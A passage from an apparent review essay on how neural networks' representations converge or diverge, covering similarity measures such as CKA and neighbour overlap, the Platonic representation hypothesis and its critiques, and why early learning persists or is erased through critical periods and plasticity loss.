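Scarce data also seems to have been essential. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs used for training, all the networks generalised whether the order was fixed or reshuffled, though they took longer with reshuffling. Averaged over five seeds, the two fixed orders took 230 passes and reshuffling took 253. When weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, was weaker, the fixed orders took 1,206 and 1,375 passes and reshuffling took 1,776.

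Changing the order also changed which examples shared a batch. With 256 pairs per batch, sorting by remainder meant that each batch contained only about nine different first numbers, all close together on the frequency-101 circle. Some of the effect may come from averaging such similar examples rather than from the order of the batches. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the contents of each batch the same and shuffling only the order of the batches. LeDoux treats both as part of the ordering.

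Modular addition is also unusually sensitive to patterns in the order of training examples, because almost any repeating pattern corresponds to a frequency that can solve the task. LeDoux acknowledges that a fixed random order might not help with other tasks. For example, a pattern in the order of photographs might not correspond to anything useful for recognising dogs.

Finally, LeDoux stopped training the successful networks once they reached 99.5%. To test for lock-in, someone would have to keep training them on freshly shuffled examples and check whether the frequency of 101 survived. It might well survive, since every frequency solves the task equally well and further examples would do little to push the network toward a different one.

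## How far separately trained models share representations

Two networks that do modular addition in the same way can have a similarity score of zero under centered kernel alignment (CKA). For models too large to reverse-engineer, researchers rely on similarity scores, methods that connect one model to another, and attempts to match individual features.

### Two similarity scores

To calculate CKA, a researcher gives both networks the same inputs and subtracts each network's average representation from all of its representations. Let K_ij be the inner product of inputs i and j in the first network, which means multiplying their representations number by number and adding the results. It is large when the two representations point the same way. Let L_ij be the same quantity in the second network. Then, summing over every pair of inputs:

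CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the k inputs closest to each input:

overlap = average over all inputs of (neighbours that both networks list) / k

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose three networks each represent six things by a single number:

| Network | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Car | Van | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
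| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 41 | 43 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 1,000 |

With k = 1, the nearest neighbour is the same in networks A and B for all three vehicles but for none of the animals. The dog's nearest neighbour, for instance, is the wolf in A and the cat in B. The overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. The networks' CKA is 0.95, because the gap between animals and vehicles is so large that swapping the wolf and the cat barely lowers it.

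Every item has the same nearest neighbour in networks A and C, so their nearest-neighbour overlap is 1. But their CKA is only 0.35, because the bus is so far from everything else in C.

CKA can fail to detect a rearrangement of similar items, while neighbour overlap doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are or where the other items lie. Rotating or uniformly enlarging a whole representation changes neither score.

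The overlap also depends on k. With k = 2, the overlap between A and B rises from 0.5 to 1, since each animal's two nearest neighbours are the other two animals. Raising k shifts the test from whether two networks agree within groups to whether they agree on the broad groups.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours two models had in common. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks had more similar representations.

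They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and the language models the captions. A pair of models scores well if images that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Most of the vision models had learned from images alone, but the CLIP models had also trained on captions.

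Language models that were better at predicting text shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models. The highest overlap was about 0.16, so even the best pair shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

They suggest three reasons why models might converge:

- Each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that can do many tasks has fewer to choose from.
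- If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to reach it.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and this preference may grow with size. It would make large models alike even where the data permit many answers.

The comparison used existing models, whose size, training data and skill tend to increase together, so it can't separate the effects of these three factors.

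Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur together from things that do not. With enough data and training, the inner product of two things a and b becomes:

inner product = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

For example, if dogs and leashes occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the inner product of their representations is log 4 plus the constant. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from words would reach the same value, provided that every event has exactly one picture and one description. Real data don't meet this condition, because captions leave things out and pictures can't convey some ideas, such as a belief in free speech. The argument also describes only the best solution, so it doesn't apply to a learner whose early training has left it at a different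 one.

### Chance raises the scores of larger models

Two unrelated networks will still have a few neighbours in common. If the data set has n inputs, each of the k neighbours in the first network's list has a k in n − 1 chance of being in the second network's list. The expected overlap is therefore:

chance overlap = k / (n − 1)

For k = 10 and n = 1,000, the chance level is 10/999, or about 0.01, regardless of the size of the networks. The overlap of 0.16 is small, but it is about 16 times the chance level.

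CKA behaves differently, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The wider a network's layers, the more numbers each representation contains, and the higher CKA tends to be by chance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for its average when someone randomly shuffles which input goes with which:

chance CKA = √(d_A × d_B) / (n − 1)

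Here d_A and d_B are roughly the number of directions in which each network's representations vary. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is about 0.1 if each network has 100 directions and about 0.39 if each has 400. Every direction in one network lines up slightly with every direction in the other by chance, and CKA squares these alignments, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

Comparisons between language models and brains may have the same problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 such studies and concludes that larger models generally match brain activity better. But in one of the studies, controlling for the size of the representations shrank or reversed this benefit.

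Depth also raises scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models will correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models provide 144 chances of a lucky match, and two 40-layer models provide 1,600. In the same way, the highest of ten die rolls averages 5.8, while a single roll averages 3.5.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

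1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the best one.
2. Randomly shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the best score again.
3. Repeat the second step a few hundred times and find the value that about 95% of the shuffled scores stay below.
4. Rescale the real score so that this threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1.

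If the real score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15/0.75, or 0.2. A score below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same images and captions as Huh and colleagues. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and other global measures showed similar drops. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

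### Which things are related, and how far apart they are

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they use four measures:

| Scale | Which things are linked | Links and their lengths |
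|---|---|---|
| Local | neighbour overlap | neighbour overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | spanning-tree overlap | spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links, chosen to minimize their total length. The overlap is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. In the earlier example, network A's tree runs dog–wolf–cat–car–van–bus and network B's runs dog–cat–wolf–car–van–bus. The trees share three of their five links, so the overlap is 0.6.

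The weighted versions count each common link by how closely the networks agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in first network / length in second)| / τ)

The test first puts the lengths on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link that is twice as long in one network as in the other counts for half when τ = 1 and for about a thousandth when τ = 0.1.

You and colleagues tested the same 204 pairs of models, with the correction for chance. Tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two were very closely correlated across pairs (0.97). Requiring the distances to agree lowered both scores at about the same rate:

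| Strictness | Local score kept | Global score kept |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, but the upward trend with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. On this evidence, models converge on which things are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are. The disagreement about distance may still be modest, since the percentages would be roughly the same if the lengths of common links typically differed by 10–20%.

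Shi and colleagues dispute the global part of this result. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so much of the tree is local. In the six-item example, all three common links are nearest-neighbour links. The only global link, which joins animals to vehicles, differs between the networks: it is cat–car in A and wolf–car in B. In real vision and language models, about 88% of the common links were nearest-neighbour links. The trees' other links still matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more often in larger models.

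Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues corrected CKA fairly. Chance CKA differs from layer to layer, and the correction compares the best real score with the best shuffled score, which may come from a different layer. If chance CKA in the widest-ranging layer grows quickly with model size, it can hide a real trend in other layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, corrected CKA still rose with size in all four families of language models they tested. This reopens the question of whether global geometry converges, but it is not strong evidence that it does, because two of the families had only three sizes each.

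More worryingly, the trend can depend on how the data are prepared. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before comparing representations. When Shi and colleagues compared middle layers in the BLOOMZ family, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with model size when they used this step and fell when they didn't. The trend for neighbour overlap remains after the correction for chance, but it may not hold under every reasonable way of measuring it.

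### Agreement on broad categories

In a collection of only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore still used the ten nearest neighbours but searched for them in much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap between two vision models or two language models was still 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections.

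With more items to choose from, a vision model may match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches it to a caption about the same make. Both matches are sensible, but they are different items. When Koepke and colleagues raised k in proportion to the size of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. This corresponds to the difference between k = 1 and k = 2 in the six-item example, and it suggests that vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on the finer arrangement within them. Koepke and colleagues point out that this much agreement could be expected from models trained on overlapping internet data.

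They also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend when ability was measured by tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) attributes this partly to the Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and overlap with a vision model was 0.46 on those captions and 0.66 on careful descriptions of photographs. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Skill at arithmetic problems did not correlate significantly with overlap.

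With good captions, overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3. This is higher than the overlap between the image and text halves of CLIP, which were trained to match each other, but well below the roughly 0.5 found between models of the same kind. These tests used about a thousand images, so they measure broad agreement and don't contradict the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at a finer scale.

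### Joining layers from two networks

A more practical test is to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Researchers freeze both parts, train a small adapter between them, and check whether the combined network still works. If it does, the later layers can use the output of the other network's early layers.

Huh and colleagues review several successful attempts to combine parts of separately trained models. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, and found that the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Other researchers have connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map and obtained good image captions. Another group described each input by its similarities to other inputs, which let them combine a network trained to read English with the output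 layers of one trained on French, without training an adapter.

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended the test to world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. Each model had a frozen encoder that turned an image into features and a predictor that learned to forecast the next image's features. The predictors had the same design and trained in the same five simulated environments, but the encoders came from four types of vision model. DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE were transformers, and ResNet was a convolutional network.

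During ten epochs of training, the SigLIP and MAE predictors generally became more similar to a DINOv2 predictor, as measured by neighbour overlap. After one epoch, the predictors were usually less alike than their encoders, and their similarity then often rose as they learned to predict, so they did not simply inherit it from the encoders. In longer runs, the similarity did not keep rising steadily. The ResNet predictor stayed different throughout. This looks a little like lock-in, since a frozen encoder is early learning that later training cannot revise, but the cause may instead be ResNet's different design.

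Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and used the combined predictor to plan actions. The table shows how often the plans succeeded in two environments.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
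| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded every time in the maze and 86–90% of the time in the wall task, while the MAE model succeeded 88% of the time in the maze and 56% in the wall task. So joining models worked fairly well in the maze, but in the harder wall task it failed almost completely when MAE supplied the first layers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the MAE model's weaker planning and to errors that build up over several predicted steps. But the MAE model on its own succeeded more than half the time in the wall task, so its early layers must contain useful information that the adapter could not pass on to the other models.

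If two networks can be joined through an adapter, one can use the other's information after some translation. The two networks may still arrange that information differently, because the adapter can rearrange it.

### Translating without a dictionary

An adapter normally learns from matched examples, such as the same picture in both networks. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no matched examples, for models that turn a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method receives embeddings of some texts from one model and of different texts from another, and learns to translate between them through a common representation.

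The method has no matched texts, so it can rely only on the overall shape of the two collections of embeddings, and it works only if both have much the same shape. The translated embeddings closely matched those the second model would have produced, even when the models differed in design, size and training data.

This is strong evidence that text models share a lot of geometry, but it is hard to extend to other kinds of data. Koepke and colleagues note that researchers who matched images to text without paired examples used small, simple sets of images.

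### Matching individual features

Two networks could also share individual features. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta Neurons", single units in different vision models that respond to the same visual patterns. But in language models, most single units respond to many unrelated things, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a long list of features and represents the first network's activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them.

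The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same model with the same data, and changed only the random seed for the starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds.

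This result compares different descriptions of a single language model, so it doesn't show that the model lacks definite features, let alone that different language models have different ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface details of the text.

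Even the unstable features had something in common. Sparse autoencoders with different seeds can divide the same small region of the model's activity in different ways, just as two surveyors can map the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. None of their axes match, but each pair covers the whole field. Counting matched features therefore understates how much two descriptions share.

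Measuring how similar two networks' features are does not establish what those features represent. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply an old problem of Fodor's to this question. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs and also for horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. Two networks with this state would get a perfect similarity score under either reading. Landau and Keren argue that what the state represents depends on how the rest of the network uses it, so similarity alone cannot show that models are converging on reality.

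### Was the order of the data different?

Most of these comparisons changed several aspects of training together:

| Evidence | What differed between the models | Did data order differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models compared with language models | type of data, training task, design, size | yes, along with everything else |
| 78 vision models | images, training task, design, size | yes, along with everything else |
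| Object and place networks joined together | training images | yes, because the images differed |
| World models | image encoder | not deliberately |
| Translation between text embeddings | design, size, training text | yes, along with everything else |
| Sparse autoencoders (Paulo and Belrose) | starting weights | no |

Models that learned from different examples must also have learned in different orders, so their similarities arose despite both differences. But the comparisons can't show how much of the models' disagreement is due to order, because none used models trained on the same material in opposite orders, as the experiment with handwritten digits did. Nearly all these models also trained on shuffled data, so their learning probably followed similar paths.

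Shi and colleagues compared four pairs of 410-million-weight Pythia language models that differed only in their random seed. They measured neighbour overlap on collections of 256 to 16,384 captions. As the collection grew, overlap among the 10 nearest neighbours fell steeply between vision and language models, but hardly changed between models with different seeds. In van der Wal and colleagues' training runs of this model, the seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the text. Changing the order of the training text therefore seems to leave even the nearest neighbours largely unchanged.

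This stability isn't guaranteed, even in a simpler network. A linear autoencoder compresses each input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. If one run stretches its compressed representation in some direction, the second half of the network can undo the stretch and reconstruct the input just as well. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of these networks from different starting weights on separate samples of the same kind of data. With ordinary gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any sample size passed strict tests of agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA. More data did not help, because different stretches fit the data equally well and the starting weights determine which one each run ends up with.

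Adding weight decay made the pairs agree reliably once each network had about 4,000 examples. In larger image networks trained on 250,000 images each, neighbours agreed in all 96 pairs even without weight decay, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

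## Why early learning persists in some cases and is erased in others

Early learning left a trace in most of the cases so far, but the traces differ in kind and in how long they lasted.

| Learner | Learned first | What persisted | For how long | What removed or reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month-old infants | English stress pattern | behaviour: dividing speech at stressed syllables | until the experiment | two minutes of words with the opposite stress |
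| Adults hearing two artificial languages | the first language | behaviour: low scores on the second | minutes | a hint, more exposure, an earlier switch or more switches |
| People adopted from abroad | sounds of the birth language | brain response to tones, faster relearning | years | unknown |
| Children who gained sight late | sharp, colourful images | behaviour: reliance on colour (cause disputed) | months or years | unknown |
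| Adults solving the egg puzzle | a complicated rule | available concepts: few found the true rule | the rest of a ten-minute session | untested |
| Image networks started on blur | coarse filters | coarse filters, and more errors on clear images | 160 epochs | ending the blur sooner |
| Digit networks with opposite histories | 0–4 or 5–9 | geometry | 50,000 shared updates | LeakyReLU, partly |
| Networks taught a hard feature first | the hard feature | feature strength | to the end of training | learning the easy feature, partly |

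Behaviour changed fastest where later evidence directly contradicted it. Later experience never tested several of the longest-lasting traces. For example, a girl who now hears only French gains nothing by losing her response to Chinese tones. The networks trained first on blurred images are an exception, because clear images favour finer filters and the networks still failed to develop them. So early learning must persist for at least two reasons.

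### When later data do not test what came first

In the example with three lessons, further training on lesson B alone left the two learners different because both already fitted it. A researcher can test whether this happens in larger networks by keeping the early training fixed and varying how much the later data determine what the network learns.

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) trained networks to fill in missing entries in tables. For example, a network might see a few thousand of the ratings that 100 viewers gave 100 films and have to predict the rest. This is possible only if the table has a simple structure, such as rank 5, where every row is a mixture of the same five patterns. The networks had several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them.

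In one experiment, a three-layer network was trained first on 1,000 entries from a table and then on a larger set from the same table. When the larger set had 1,250 or 1,500 entries, a long first phase made the network worse at predicting the remaining entries. With more entries, the first phase did no lasting harm. The second phase always lasted 30,000 epochs, so this difference was due to the additional data, not longer training.

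In another experiment, the networks trained on a rank-10 table and then on a different table of rank 5. A long first phase harmed learning of the second table when the networks saw 2,000 entries of each table, but not when they saw 3,000 or 4,000. A rank-10 table of this size has 1,900 free numbers, so a network with ten patterns left over from the first table can probably come close to fitting 2,000 entries of the second while keeping all ten patterns. It is much less likely to do so with 4,000. Starting with a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm.

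### When an early feature has already removed the error

Gradient descent changes a network only while there is error left to reduce. If an early feature removes the error, an alternative that would have worked just as well may never develop. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) provides the mathematics for linear networks.

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Let v be the weight into the hidden unit and w the weight out of it. The output is w × v × input, so the strength of the connection is a = wv. If the data call for a strength of s, the error is ½(s − wv)², and gradient descent gives:

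dv/dt = w(s − a)

dw/dt = v(s − a)

Here t is training time, in units that absorb the learning rate. The strength a changes at the rate w × dv/dt + v × dw/dt, which equals (w² + v²)(s − a). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so w² and v² are both a. Therefore:

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. Solving the equation gives the time that the strength takes to grow from a₀ to a:

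t = (1 / 2s) × ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

Suppose two components start at 0.001, one with a target of s = 2 and the other with s = 1. The stronger one reaches half its target at t = 1.90 and 99% of it at t = 3.05. The weaker one reaches the same fractions of its target at t = 3.45 and t = 5.75. When the stronger component is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 4% of its target.

With a single layer, the equation would be da/dt = s − a, and both components would be half learned at t = 0.69. The second layer makes the network learn the stronger component first.

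A larger network has many such components, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. Saxe and colleagues show that these components can grow independently if the starting weights are suitable. More common features tend to have larger targets, so a network should learn them earlier. This fits a result from Lampinen and colleagues. Their networks represented features present in half of the examples more strongly than equally difficult features present in a tenth, even though the networks computed both perfectly.

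#### Two pathways for one component

So far both components reach their targets, so there is an order of learning but no lock-in. That changes when two parts of a network can learn the same component. Kleinman and colleagues studied networks with two pathways whose outputs add up. With two layers in each pathway, the strengths a and b follow:

da/dt = 2a(s − a − b)

db/dt = 2b(s − a − b)

Both pathways learn from the same remaining error and, at any moment, grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio of a to b stays constant while both are learning. If s = 2 and a and b both start at 0.001, both end at 1.

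Now suppose that something blocks learning in the second pathway until the first has reached 1. The ratio is then 1,000 to 1, and it stays there, so the pathways end at 1.998 and 0.002. If the block comes when both have reached 0.99, only 0.02 of the target is left to learn, and they end at about 1.01 and 0.99. The network gives the same outputs in every case, but the early block permanently leaves the first pathway producing nearly all of the output, while the late block hardly changes each pathway's share.

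Depth makes this imbalance worse. If each pathway had only one layer, a and b would grow by equal amounts instead of equal percentages, and the early block would leave them at about 1.5 and 0.5. Kleinman and colleagues simulated pathways with 2 to 13 layers and found a larger effect in deeper ones.

They also trained a network with four layers in each pathway on a task with several features. When they blocked one pathway for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. A block of the same length in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned, and a late block affected none.

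In the most informative experiment, Kleinman and colleagues removed the competition between two pathways for a single feature. They blocked one pathway for 200 epochs and permanently stopped the other from carrying that feature. Once the block ended, the first pathway learned that feature and no others. So the first pathway could still learn, but it had nothing else to learn from because the other pathway already carried the remaining features.

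In 1972 Guillery found something similar in animals that had one eye covered early in life. When he damaged a small part of the open eye's retina, the covered eye later gained vision only in the matching area. In kittens, covering one eye also does more harm than covering both. The equations predict this because blocking both pathways leaves their ratio unchanged.

This mechanism explains lasting differences in a network's method better than lasting differences in its performance. It might still explain the harm from early blur. If coarse filters and some memorising are enough to fit the training images, there may be little error left to drive the learning of finer filters. Testing this would require measuring the error that remained on the training images after the switch to sharp images.

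### When a network becomes worse at learning

Networks can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photographs. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers tested the networks on each task right after training on it, so forgetting could not lower the scores. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

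In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of image, then 10, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the old ones. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The lasting effect here is that the network gets worse at learning whatever comes next, even though it doesn't retain any particular early concept or habit. Order matters because the network is more flexible during early lessons than during later ones.

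Loss of plasticity can't fully explain critical periods. Kleinman and colleagues found critical periods in linear networks, which do not lose plasticity according to *FIRE* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of resetting weights.

#### Starting from a trained network

Even a small amount of earlier training can make a network less accurate on new data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image network on a random half of their CIFAR-10 training images until it stopped improving, then on all of them. It classified 74.4% of new images correctly, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on all the images from the start. Both networks fitted their training images equally well. The first half was a random sample, so the early images were fewer but not misleading. A few epochs of training on them were enough to lower accuracy on new images somewhat.

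Logistic regression, which has a bowl-shaped error surface, did only slightly worse (33.3% against 33.8%). When Ash and Adams changed the learning rate or batch size, some networks that started from trained weights matched networks trained from scratch, but they took just as long to train. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had recovered by losing most of their early learning.

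A method called shrink and perturb works better. Before each new round of training, it changes every weight:

new weight = λ × old weight + a small random number

Here λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a two-layer network without biases gives "cat" a score of 6 and "dog" a score of 2, which means 98% confidence in "cat". Halving all the weights divides the scores by four, to 1.5 and 0.5. "Cat" still wins, but with only 73% confidence, so the network again has error to learn from.

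Ash and Adams found that, without this step, new images produced much larger gradients than familiar ones. Shrinking and perturbing the weights evened out the gradients, and the networks then did about as well as those trained from scratch, in less time. Starting from a trained network may therefore be a disadvantage partly because early learning has already removed some of the error, which was also the problem with the two pathways.

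#### Plasticity in language models

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings. The models cycled through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens of one before moving to the next. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its error fell, and threw the copy away.

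In the larger models, learning the other languages at first helped with Vietnamese. But every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently. Larger models lasted longer:

number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This prediction extrapolates to three times the size of the largest model tested, and some of the points did not lie close to the fitted curve.

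The three smallest models also lost plasticity without sudden changes of language, when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight. The 27-million-weight model became less efficient at learning than it had been at the first test after training on 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. This fits *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), which reports that gradual changes do less damage than abrupt ones.

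The cause of the plasticity loss is still unclear. In the 53-million-weight model, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity and showed no increase in inactive units after the fifth cycle. The size of the weights and the behaviour of the attention layers were not consistently related to the loss either.

### When a learner searches near what it has stored

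Zhao and colleagues attributed the order effect in the egg puzzle to a limited search that reuses stored ideas. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (Zhou, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar model to melodies. The model stores useful patterns, such as "go up three steps from D". Storing a pattern reduces the memory needed for later melodies that contain it, and makes the model more likely to try that pattern on new melodies.

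The model has separate limits on how many candidates it tries and how far back it can revise. Given the notes D, E, F, B, it may treat them as a rising scale with a wrong last note. When three more Bs follow, a model that can revise far enough back will divide the melody into a rising D, E, F and a repeated B.

In simulations, trying more candidates helped only modestly once the model had a good library, while more revision kept improving its results. This suggests that a learner stuck with a poor early concept may gain more from reconsidering old evidence than from thinking of more ideas.

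Zhou and colleagues also tested 96 people, who learned short melodies, recalled them and predicted how they would continue. The full model fitted 53 of these people better than any of the four alternative models. People paused longer where the model started a new pattern, and their mistakes often simplified the melody. These results support the idea that people store and reuse patterns. But Zhou and colleagues varied the search limits only in simulation, so the experiment does not show that limited search causes order effects in people.

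### What erases history

Some traces of earlier training are stored outside the weights, and a researcher can clear them. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis list momentum and the running averages that some networks use to normalise their activity. Momentum left over from earlier training does not explain the results with digits or with eight languages, because both experiments reset the optimiser between phases.

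Mixing or repeating the data erases the effects of early learning when only one answer fits all the data, as in the three-lesson example. Otherwise it mainly restores what the learner has forgotten. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, the digit networks still had different geometry afterward.

Weight decay sometimes determines which of several equally good solutions a network reaches, as it did for the pairs of linear autoencoders in the previous section. It would not do so for the two pathways above, because weight decay of strength d changes their equations to da/dt = 2a(s − a − b − d) and db/dt = 2b(s − a − b − d), which still keep the ratio of a to b constant.

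Shrinking the weights also keeps their ratio, but adding noise does not. After the early block, the weights in the two pathways are about 1.41 and 0.045. Shrinking them to a tenth gives 0.141 and 0.0045. Random changes of about 0.1 would then largely obscure the difference, giving the second pathway a fair chance of learning something, but most of what the first pathway had learned would also be lost.

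Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, erases earlier learning more selectively, resetting only a tiny proportion of the least-used units at each step. In the experiment with 100 kinds of image, it eliminated the loss of plasticity, while shrink and perturb only reduced it. Penalising large weights also worked well on the long series of two-way tasks. Dohare and colleagues conclude that a network trained by gradient descent needs a lasting source of randomness to keep learning.

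Networks sometimes reorganise late in training without a reset. In grokking, for example, a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Its early solution already fitted those examples, so low training error does not always preserve what a network learned first.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links this to the effective learning rate, which is the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Weights tend to grow during training, so a step of fixed size changes the network less. A perpendicular step of 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but one of length 10 by only 0.6 degrees. The paper reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of the feature learning normally seen early in training, so some rigidity may be reversible. The experiments on blur did not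 test this, because even their constant learning rate was low.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

The best evidence comes from experiments in which changing the proposed cause made the effect disappear. Kleinman and colleagues ran two such experiments. In one they gave networks more entries of a table, and in the other they removed the competition for one feature. Both used linear networks, which are much simpler than the networks in the table at the start of this section.

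Resetting weights has restored learning in large image networks, so something in the old weights must have been impairing it. The cause is unclear from these experiments because a reset changes the size of the weights, the number of inactive units and the remaining error at once.

The only relevant intervention on the digit networks was replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which left most of the difference in place. A stronger test would use new images in the final phase, or shrink and perturb both networks' weights before that phase.

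Most of the explanations for the human cases are only consistent with the results. Nobody can test them by resetting a child's early vision or giving an adopted teenager a different first language. The egg puzzle is the easiest case to test. If a hint to start again with the simple eggs led most people to the rule, limited search would be a good explanation, and the early concept would be easy to remove.

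## Whether order dependence counts against shared abstractions

Learning things in different orders can leave lasting differences between two learners who still use the same concepts, so a lasting effect of order is not automatically evidence against shared abstractions. Whether it is depends on what the natural abstraction hypothesis claims and on the argument for it.

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

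- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- **Human-compatibility:** people already use these summaries in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle. Wentworth thinks chaos is one major reason such short summaries are enough. When balls bounce around in a box, collisions magnify any small uncertainty about their positions. Eventually, the only facts about the starting arrangement that help with prediction are the quantities that collisions conserve, such as the total energy.

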